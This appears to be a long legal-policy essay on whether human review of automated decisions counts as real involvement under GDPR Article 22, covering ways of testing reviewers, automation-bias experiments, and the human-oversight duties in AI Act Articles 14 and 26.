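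Uber's rule that two employees must agree could have produced another kind of record, a log of their disagreements. If two employees judge each case separately, they will sometimes disagree, and each disagreement means a human stopped the software's result. Such a log would have been persuasive. But if the second employee can see the first one's answer before giving her own, she can easily copy it, so two signatures don't prove that both employees, or even one, reviewed the case.

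### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer decides differently from the software. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious, particularly if the software is known to make mistakes, but a higher rate doesn't prove that anyone is reviewing well.

Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them wrong. A careful reviewer reverses 150 decisions, of which 120 were wrong and 30 were correct. A bored colleague knows that his manager dislikes an override rate of zero, so he reverses 150 of the same 10,000 decisions at random. Since 2 percent of the decisions are wrong, he can expect to catch about three errors.

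| | Software alone | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reversed | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Override rate | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Errors caught | 0 | 120 | about 3 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 0 | 30 | about 147 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 200 | 110 | about 344 |

The careful reviewer nearly halves the number of wrong decisions, while her colleague leaves more of them than the software would have made by itself. Judged by override rate alone, the two reviewers would seem equally good.

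The random reviewer also exposes a problem with the Working Party's phrase "actual influence on the result". He changed 150 results, so he literally had plenty of influence, but nobody would call it meaningful. The Dutch authority's version of the test handles this case better because it depends on whether a person's assessment determined the consequences, and he didn't assess anything.

The reversal rate also depends on the software. If a new version makes ten errors in 10,000 cases, an equally careful reviewer might reverse eight decisions, and her rate would fall from 1.5 percent to 0.08 percent. A regulator that demanded a minimum rate would punish the company for buying better software and give reviewers a reason to reverse correct decisions.

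A company could learn more by asking an independent expert to re-examine the reversals. The expert would agree with 120 of the careful reviewer's 150 and about three of her colleague's. This would expose the random reviewer, but not the errors a reviewer had missed. The expert would agree with every reversal by someone who reversed only the five most blatant errors, even though that person had left the other 195 in place.

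### Test cases with known errors

To find the missed errors, the company needs cases where it already knows the right answer. It can take old files in which someone later found a mistake, or create new ones, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. It must make sure that the result of a test never reaches a real person.

The careful reviewer catches 120 of 200 errors, or 60 percent. If the test errors are about as difficult as real ones, she should catch about six out of ten test errors. The random reviewer reverses 1.5 percent of all decisions, so he will most likely catch none. Even a test this small can distinguish them, because she would catch at least three errors about 99 percent of the time, and he would do so less than once in 2,000 tests.

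The test also needs cases that were decided correctly, preferably ones that look suspicious. Otherwise a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score. The errors must also be of the kinds that matter. Past mistakes usually came to light through complaints, so a test built only from them would leave out people who never complain. And if reviewers can recognise the test files, perhaps because they all arrive on the first Monday of the month, the company will measure only how well they review when they know they are being tested.

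A good test result shows that reviewers can notice errors and are willing to act on them. It would have helped Uber, which had no figures to offer. But Article 22 concerns a decision about one person, and a reviewer who catches 60 percent of test errors may still have clicked through a particular driver's file without reading it. Test results make it more believable that she read the file, and they work best alongside a note or log entry from the case itself.

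### Sarra's standard

Claudio Sarra (2025) proposed that human involvement should count only if a person made a specific and demonstrable intervention in the decision that could alter the outcome. He developed this standard as part of an argument that Article 22 and the AI Act conflict, but it can be judged separately from that argument.

A court that required a "specific" intervention would have decided the Uber case quickly, because Uber could show one only for the driver it had interviewed. Its protocols, training and team in Kraków are general arrangements. The standard also excludes a bank clerk who can reject the software's result but never considers doing so.

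One objection is that a reviewer who rightly agrees with the software changes nothing. The careful reviewer in the example left 9,850 of 10,000 decisions unchanged, and was right to in 9,770 of them. If her involvement counted only when she changed a result, 98.5 percent of her decisions would be solely automated, however thoroughly she had worked. To avoid this, she would have to overrule the software even when it was right.

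Like the Working Party's test, Sarra's avoids this absurd result, because the intervention only has to be *able* to alter the outcome. But it also has to be "demonstrable", which is difficult when the reviewer agrees with the original decision, because an agreement after an hour's thought looks the same in the records as one after a second. The reviewer therefore has to record some of her reasoning, such as what she checked and what would have changed her mind. In the driver's case, she might write that she looked for a road closure on the day of the cancellations and found none. That takes a minute or two per case, which adds up in a large operation but is a small burden compared with someone's livelihood.

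"Demonstrable" is harder to defend as part of the definition, because a human decision doesn't become automated when the bank loses its records. Sarra's standard makes more sense as a rule of evidence, under which a court treats a decision as solely automated unless the controller can show a specific intervention. A controller with no evidence would lose either way, but under a rule of evidence, a bank that had lost its records could still try to prove the intervention through the loan officer's testimony.

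## Whether qualified reviewers correct the machine in experiments

Regulators expect a reviewer with authority, competence, relevant information and enough time to notice when the software is wrong and decide differently. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the software's output or using questions with agreed answers. Many recent experiments come from medicine, where participants are highly qualified and questions usually have a right answer.

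### Doctors who answered first

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After judging whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

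The doctors clearly did better with CORA than without it. But a controller that adds a reviewer needs to compare the software alone with the software plus a reviewer, which the published counts allow. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5 percent), while the doctors' final answers were right in 608, or 36 fewer. The doctors caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, but they also replaced 67 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

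The physicians' resistance to bad advice depended heavily on whether they thought CORA's sources supported it:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

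The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by CORA may have rated its sources more favorably. The result is still a reason for caution about the legal test's information requirement, because citations give a reviewer more information but can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

The experiment probably understates what a reviewer can contribute elsewhere. The physicians had only the text of each question and could not examine a patient, whereas the reviewer in the Working Party's example takes account of other factors. On the other hand, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model. With GPT-5, it answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly, so a reviewer would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

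### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 percent on average, against 84.9 percent for those who received error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

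According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors may have done more harm among those who read them. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians given erroneous advice would have done better by ignoring ChatGPT.

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

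Expertise helps reviewers catch the machine's errors, but it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask about a reviewer's expertise, but it can't assume that an expert will correct the machine.

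There is less evidence on the effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI support. In 38 of these, about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong advice. They did this no more often under time pressure, though the resulting estimates seem to have been further off.

How reassuring a rate of 7 percent is depends on which decisions are counted. Chanda's physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, which is 2 percent of all their decisions but 35 percent of the 48 in which that could have happened. An organisation that wants its reviewers to look independent will prefer the first figure, but the second better measures how well they protect someone the software has got wrong.

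### Recruiters and bankers who resisted the software

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in human resources and banking, two fields that matter a great deal for Article 22. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals' earnings depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

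Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by following the grades. The generic model still influenced them. Professionals who decided without a model favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians.

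The Commission has summarised this result twice. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both are true, because the advice had a modest effect and the warning about discrimination did little to reduce it.

These professionals would probably satisfy Article 22's test of human involvement, because they often decided against the software for their own reasons. They still failed to prevent discrimination. The experiment therefore weakens the assumption that real human influence protects people, but it gives no reason to call the decisions solely automated. It also supports the demand for criteria, because participants said in follow-up interviews that they wanted more guidance on when to override the software, and they put their company's interests before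 their own view of fairness.

Laypeople in an American experiment were much more compliant. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 online participants to choose three of five job candidates in four minutes. Two White candidates and two from another racial group had similarly good résumés, and the fifth was unqualified. Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When a simulated AI recommended only White or only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured the same group about 90 percent of the time. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them.

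Both professional experience and the task may explain some of the contrast with the Commission's experiment. The four résumés were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and no single choice was a mistake. The discrimination appeared only across many choices, so a conscientious recruiter who reviews one file at a time could never notice it.

### Whether deference is general

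Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, questioned whether people generally defer to algorithms. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In a second study, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of the prediction's source.

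A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made officials more alert. The Dutch police officers in *'Just like I thought'* also didn't trust software blindly. They followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. Officers who do this can reject faulty advice, but it is also harder for a fair system to correct a biased officer.

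These results qualify the claim that automation bias is universal, but the comparison with a human expert matters less for Article 22. A clerk who copies the computer's recommendation isn't making the decision, even if he would copy a colleague's just as readily and so has no special bias towards machines.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

Ben Green (2022) drew a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He and Yiling Chen had earlier run experiments on risk scores for criminal defendants. As *Man and machine* (2026) reports, Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm. The advice also had racially unequal effects for high-risk defendants.

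Green examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a human will supervise it, and if the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that human. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system.

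The worry about legitimacy holds even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 people a year, and a legislature allows its use because it expects reviewers to catch 90 of those refusals. If they catch 34, about the same proportion as Chanda's physicians, 66 people are wrongly refused instead of 10. The legislature might not have allowed the software if it had expected that result.

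Green's premise about human ability is harder to generalise. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews field studies in which experts did better. Child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another study, hotline workers narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation from 20 to 9 percent. But discretion can also add to unfairness. After a bail reform in Kentucky, judges departed from the recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

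### What better working conditions can change

A defender of human oversight could reply that organisations could improve the bad conditions they put reviewers in. One proposal is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the software's. Chanda's physicians did this and still gave up right answers, but the study had no comparison group that saw CORA first, so we can't tell whether it helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or second.

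Recording the reviewer's answer first also creates evidence. If the bank's clerk enters "approve" before the software shows "refuse", the bank can later see whose view prevailed and why. This only works if the clerk assesses the application properly before seeing the software's answer, in which case the software saves him little work.

Better interfaces have shown some promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

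Three other language models produced the rating and the light. The interface helped physicians exercise judgement if a red light made them examine a case more carefully, but if they simply obeyed it, they were deferring to more software. Such deference could be good for patients, but a bank couldn't call it human involvement. Explanations are less promising. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

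The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still scored lower with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without solving the problem. The physicians also had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than most reviewers of routine applications get. Giving rushed clerks fewer cases would let them read the files, but it wouldn't guarantee that they caught the errors.

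### From experiments to one organisation

These experiments can help a court decide what evidence to ask for, but their averages cannot show that a particular clerk rubber-stamped a particular refusal. They give a court good reason not to accept a job title or a training certificate as proof of real review. They are less informative about reviewers' authority, because participants in the laboratory studies were free to reject the advice and had no manager urging them to agree. Participants also met far more errors than most reviewers would at work. In the Pakistani trial, half of the cases seen by the group with flawed advice contained an error.

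Many decisions under Article 22 also have no agreed right answer. Two good recruiters may prefer different candidates, for example. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to prove legally that automation bias influenced an overseer when standards of correctness are unstable.

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a field experiment at a selective American university. Admissions officers read 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows an effect of about one point, which isn't trivial when only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, but the score clearly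 didn't determine the decision in most cases.

A bank could test its clerks this way if it had two scores and no reason to think one was worse. Suppose the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for each of 1,000 applicants, and the bank randomly shows the clerks the higher score for 500 of them and the lower score for the rest. If the clerks approve 450 applicants in the first group and 50 in the second, the score settles most of these decisions. If they approve 260 and 240, it has little effect. The result would be good evidence on whether the score plays the "determining role" that mattered in SCHUFA. It wouldn't show that the clerks decide well, so the bank would still need test files with known errors.

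## What the AI Act requires of human overseers

Article 22 does not require a bank to employ a clerk. Under the AI Act, however, if the scoring software is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it, and the bank must appoint people to do so. Green's objection to rules that depend on human oversight therefore applies more directly to the AI Act than to Article 22.

The provider's duty is in Article 14 and the bank's in Article 26. The amending act of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), postponed both duties but didn't change the wording of either article.

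### What the provider must design

Article 14, titled "Human oversight", is mostly about the product. Its first paragraph, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider would struggle to defend the one-word screen in the loan example, because a clerk can't oversee a calculation when he sees only its result.

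Under the second paragraph, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so it is meant as a backstop. A provider that knows its software gives women lower scores can't leave the problem to the bank's clerks, because the Act separately requires the provider to look for bias in its data and correct it. As written, at least, these rules answer part of Green's worry that a human supervisor makes a flawed system look acceptable.

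The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Suppose it sells software as an aid to a clerk's judgement but knows that rushed clerks confirm whatever appears on the screen. Confirming results this way is arguably foreseeable misuse, and the design should make it harder.

The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Software that rejects 4,800 job applicants overnight presumably needs more oversight than software that suggests interview questions. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the bank, the provider might build a screen that shows the main reasons for a score, and recommend that no clerk handle more than 40 files a day.

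The provider has to choose both kinds of measure before it sells the system, without knowing how busy any particular bank will be. It may be tempted to address the harder part only by adding a sentence to the manual that tells clerks to consider each case carefully.

### What overseers must be able to do

The fourth paragraph is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

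- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

An overseer could have all five abilities and never use them. The paragraph requires the provider only to make oversight possible, so a well-designed scoring system could comply even if the bank's clerks kept confirming every refusal.

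The ability to remain aware of automation bias is probably the least useful. In the experiments, physicians trained in AI still scored lower with flawed advice, and a warning did little to change recruiters' and bankers' choices. A provider could print a similar warning on every screen and claim to have made overseers aware. It would be better to test the interface with planted errors, as the researchers did with their traffic lights, to see whether people catch more of them.

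The stop button makes obvious sense for a machine with moving parts. For credit scoring, a safe halt presumably means that applications wait or go to a person. If the clerk can't assess a loan himself, stopping the software also stops the lending, so the overseer will be under pressure not to press the button. The ability to stop the system is of little use unless the bank has staff who can take over.

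Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate checks should stop the second person from simply copying the first, a possible weakness in Uber's two-person rule. The Act's requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though these are among the fields where a false match could do the most harm.

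### Whom the deployer must appoint

Under Article 26, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, but may organise its own staff and resources to implement the oversight measures.

The article doesn't require an overseer to look at every case. A bank could appoint an experienced credit analyst who checks the refusal rates each week, investigates when refusals in one town double, and suspends the software if she finds a fault. That could be valuable oversight, even though she would take no part in individual refusals. If the provider's instructions require someone to review each refusal, the bank also needs reviewers.

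Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk within the meaning of the Act, they must tell the provider and the authority and suspend its use. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, but they must still appoint competent overseers.

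The deployer must keep the system's automatically generated logs, so far as it controls them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for an applicant who needs evidence in a lawsuit. The logs may record when the software produced a score, but not necessarily what a clerk thought about it, so the bank still needs the case notes that Uber lacked.

The 2026 amendments softened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. This doesn't excuse a bank that assigns an untrained overseer, because Article 26 still requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and training.

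One provision of Article 26 does use the wording of Article 22. When police use remote biometric identification on recorded material, they may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person "based solely on the output". This rule is narrower than Article 22, which also covers favourable decisions and significant non-legal effects. A court would probably still ask whether the officer who confirmed the match contributed anything.

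### Which phrases resemble the Article 22 guidance

Parts of the AI Act closely resemble the Article 29 Working Party's test for human involvement, while others have no equivalent in it.

| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Closest point in the Working Party's test |
|---|---|
| Overseers have the necessary "competence, training and authority" | The reviewer has the "authority and competence to change the decision" |
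| They can disregard, override or reverse the output | The reviewer has "actual influence on the result" |
| The deployer gives them the necessary support | None, though the Spanish and Dutch authorities ask about time, tools and pressure |
| They can interpret the output correctly | None, though the Portuguese authority required criteria for interpreting scores |
| They can remain aware of automation bias | None |
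| They can monitor the system for anomalies and stop it | None |
| The provider designs the system for oversight | None, because the test concerns the controller |
| None | The reviewer considers all the relevant data |

The Working Party and Article 26 both call for authority, but the Working Party specified authority to change the decision, while Article 26 does not state what the overseer must have authority to do. The sensible reading is that she needs authority to use the abilities in Article 14. On that reading, the bank would breach Article 26 if its analyst could watch the refusal rates but had no power to suspend the software. Whether she must also be able to reverse a single refusal may depend on what is "appropriate and proportionate" for credit scoring, which a bank could dispute.

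The last row follows from the overseer's different task. Someone who monitors a system needs to know about its errors and limits, and may never open an applicant's file. Article 26 requires deployers who control the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative, but this covers the data that go into the software, and a reviewer might need other information.

### Systems that escape these duties

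Not every AI system in a sensitive field is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Even a system with a listed use can escape through what lawyers call the filter, in Article 6(3). As the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out, a system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that the system is intended for one of four purposes:

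1. to perform a narrow procedural task
2. to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
3. to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a proper human review follows
4. to prepare for an assessment

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. Software performs a narrow procedural task if it sorts school applications by the grade applied for or detects duplicates, but not if it scores or ranks applications or labels documents as more or less useful. The recruiter's software, which moves 4,800 low-scoring applications into a "read later" folder, would therefore fail this condition even if it rejected nobody.

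A provider can't avoid high-risk classification just by adding a human either. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether that use is on the high-risk list. It can only help to show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished human work. If software recommends refusing a particular applicant, the Commission regards its role as decisive rather than preparatory, even though a person makes the final decision.

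A company might try to divide one system into several small components: one that extracts data, another that compares applicants and a third that displays the result. The Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that this could materially change how the exemptions apply, though genuinely separable components can still qualify for an exemption on their own.

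The draft's explanation of the third purpose in the list is the closest thing to an official definition of real review under the AI Act. It describes a "proper" human review as "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer must consider the system's result together with the elements that went into the earlier human assessment, and the system must flag any discrepancy and provide information about it. This closely resembles the Working Party's guidance, but it applies only to tools that check finished human work and doesn't define effective oversight under Article 14.

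### Why profiling rules out the filter

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the Commission's draft cites the Working Party's guidelines to explain it. Credit scoring meets that definition, so a provider of credit scoring software can't use the filter. A customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and contents doesn't profile anyone.

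The rule probably exists because providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the filter. If profiling systems could use it, every seller of scores could argue that its customers treat the score as one factor among many. A bank's reliance on the score was central in SCHUFA, but it does not affect whether the filter applies. Software that scores a bank's applicants is equally high-risk whether the bank's underwriters check everything or the bank follows the score in almost all cases.

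The rule can also apply to tools meant to improve human decisions. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The system would qualify for the filter if it didn't profile the recruiters. A company that wants to find out who is rubber-stamping can count overrides in a spreadsheet without difficulty, but an AI tool that rates individual reviewers may itself be high-risk.

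A provider that uses the filter must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments shortened the entry. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can demand the assessment and, if they disagree with it, order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### When the duties start

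Under the dates set by the European Parliament and Council, Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, if EU safety law requires an outside body to assess that product. Some medical devices fall into this group. The amendments moved machinery to a separate regime, although the National Law Review lists it in this group. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, it may limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 14, where existing safety law gives at least equivalent protection.

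The Act applies to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. If one unit was put on the market before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. For example, a provider could sell its scoring software to one bank in November 2027 and sell the same version to other banks in 2029, and none of those banks would need an overseer under Article 26. Banks often update their scoring models, so the exemption may depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

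This makes the postponement effectively longer than the 16 months between the old and new dates. If an unchanged scoring system refuses an applicant in 2031, Articles 14 and 26 might not protect that applicant at all. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to such a refusal and will continue to.

### Penalties

Under Article 99(4), a provider or deployer that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amending regulation did not change those amounts. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million. A breach of Article 22 of the GDPR can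 bring a larger fine, up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover.

These are maximums. Member states set the detailed penalty rules, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures, and must take the Commission's guidelines into account.

Different authorities may judge the design of an oversight arrangement and the choice of people to carry it out. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a company sells a recruitment tool to an unrelated employer, the AI Office would decide whether the tool's design complies with Article 14, and a national authority would decide whether the employer appointed suitable overseers under Article 26. If the oversight turned out to be token, either authority might attribute the failure to the part that the other one supervises.

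### Guidelines, standards and rulings

The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but not yet on how people should oversee them. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) dates the draft to 19 May 2026. The draft isn't binding, but the law firm expects market surveillance authorities to use it as a benchmark. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the consultation ran until 23 July and formal adoption would follow. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a final version yet.

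The draft came more than three months late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that it was due on 2 February 2026 and that the delay played a key role in getting the postponement approved quickly. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

Guidelines on oversight itself should follow, because Article 96, as amended, requires the Commission to explain how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both oversight duties. The article sets no deadline, but the preamble to the amending regulation calls for support measures to be ready in due time.

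Harmonised standards are late too. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The bodies have been working on a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. Parliament and the Council cited the late standards as one of their reasons for the postponement they adopted in July 2026. A standard could specify what an overseer's screen must show, or how to test whether people notice errors. It will probably be less useful for judging whether a particular bank gives its clerks enough time, because that depends more on the bank's staffing than on the product.

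Articles 14 and 26 don't apply before December 2027, so no court or authority can have penalised an organisation for ineffective oversight under them yet. A judge might mention Article 14 in a case about something else. The first dispute under either article will also have to involve a system that the grace period doesn't cover, so a Court of Justice ruling on what makes oversight effective is probably years away.

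## Whether adding a human reviewer removes Article 22's protections

The bank in the loan example may decide that the simplest way to satisfy the AI Act is to have its clerk read every refusal before it goes out. If he does this properly, a human is involved in each decision and Article 22 no longer applies. Improving the process therefore takes away the applicants' rights under the article.

### What a refused applicant can claim

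Suppose two banks refuse the same woman. At the first, software refuses her directly and the bank relies on the exception for contracts. At the second, a clerk studies her file and decides against her. Under the GDPR her position is roughly this:

| | Software alone refused her | A clerk really decided |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground the bank needs | An Article 22 exception and an ordinary lawful basis | An ordinary lawful basis |
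| Information about the software's logic | Yes | Disputed |
| Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a way to contest the refusal | Yes | No |
| Use of sensitive data, such as health data | Only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest | The GDPR's general rules on sensitive data |
| Access to her data and correction of errors | Yes | Yes |

The right to information can be valuable. In March 2022 the Swedish data protection authority fined the bank Klarna over its notice about automated credit decisions. According to Mike, the notice listed the types of data Klarna used, but the authority also wanted it to include the circumstances that always led to a refusal. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) recounts that the Hamburg authority fined a company €492,000 after it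 used an algorithm to refuse people without human oversight and didn't properly explain the refusals when they asked. At the second bank, the woman might get no such explanation, because national courts disagree on whether the right covers decisions a human made.

She would also have no right under Article 22 to make the second bank reconsider its decision. If the clerk relied on a debt she had already repaid, the bank would have to correct its records, but the GDPR wouldn't clearly require it to reconsider the loan.

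The rest of the GDPR still applies to both banks. The Spanish authority accepted that CaixaBank's employees used their own judgement, so Article 22 didn't apply, but it still fined the bank €6 million because it hadn't adequately informed customers about their profiles and had bundled its requests for consent. In *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly reminds organisations whose staff take part in decisions that they still need a lawful basis and must treat people fairly. For example, people might not expect a lender to refuse them a loan because of their social media posts, whether or not a human signs the refusal.

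People can also object to profiling based on the organisation's legitimate interests or on a public task. The organisation must then stop unless it has a compelling reason to continue. The right doesn't cover processing that is necessary for a contract, so the woman may be able to object at the second bank but not at the first. Objecting there is of little use to her, because stopping the profiling doesn't get her the loan.

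Other laws can fill part of the gap. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets a borrower ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, even if that processing isn't the only basis for the decision. For an ordinary consumer loan, the woman should therefore have similar rights at both banks.

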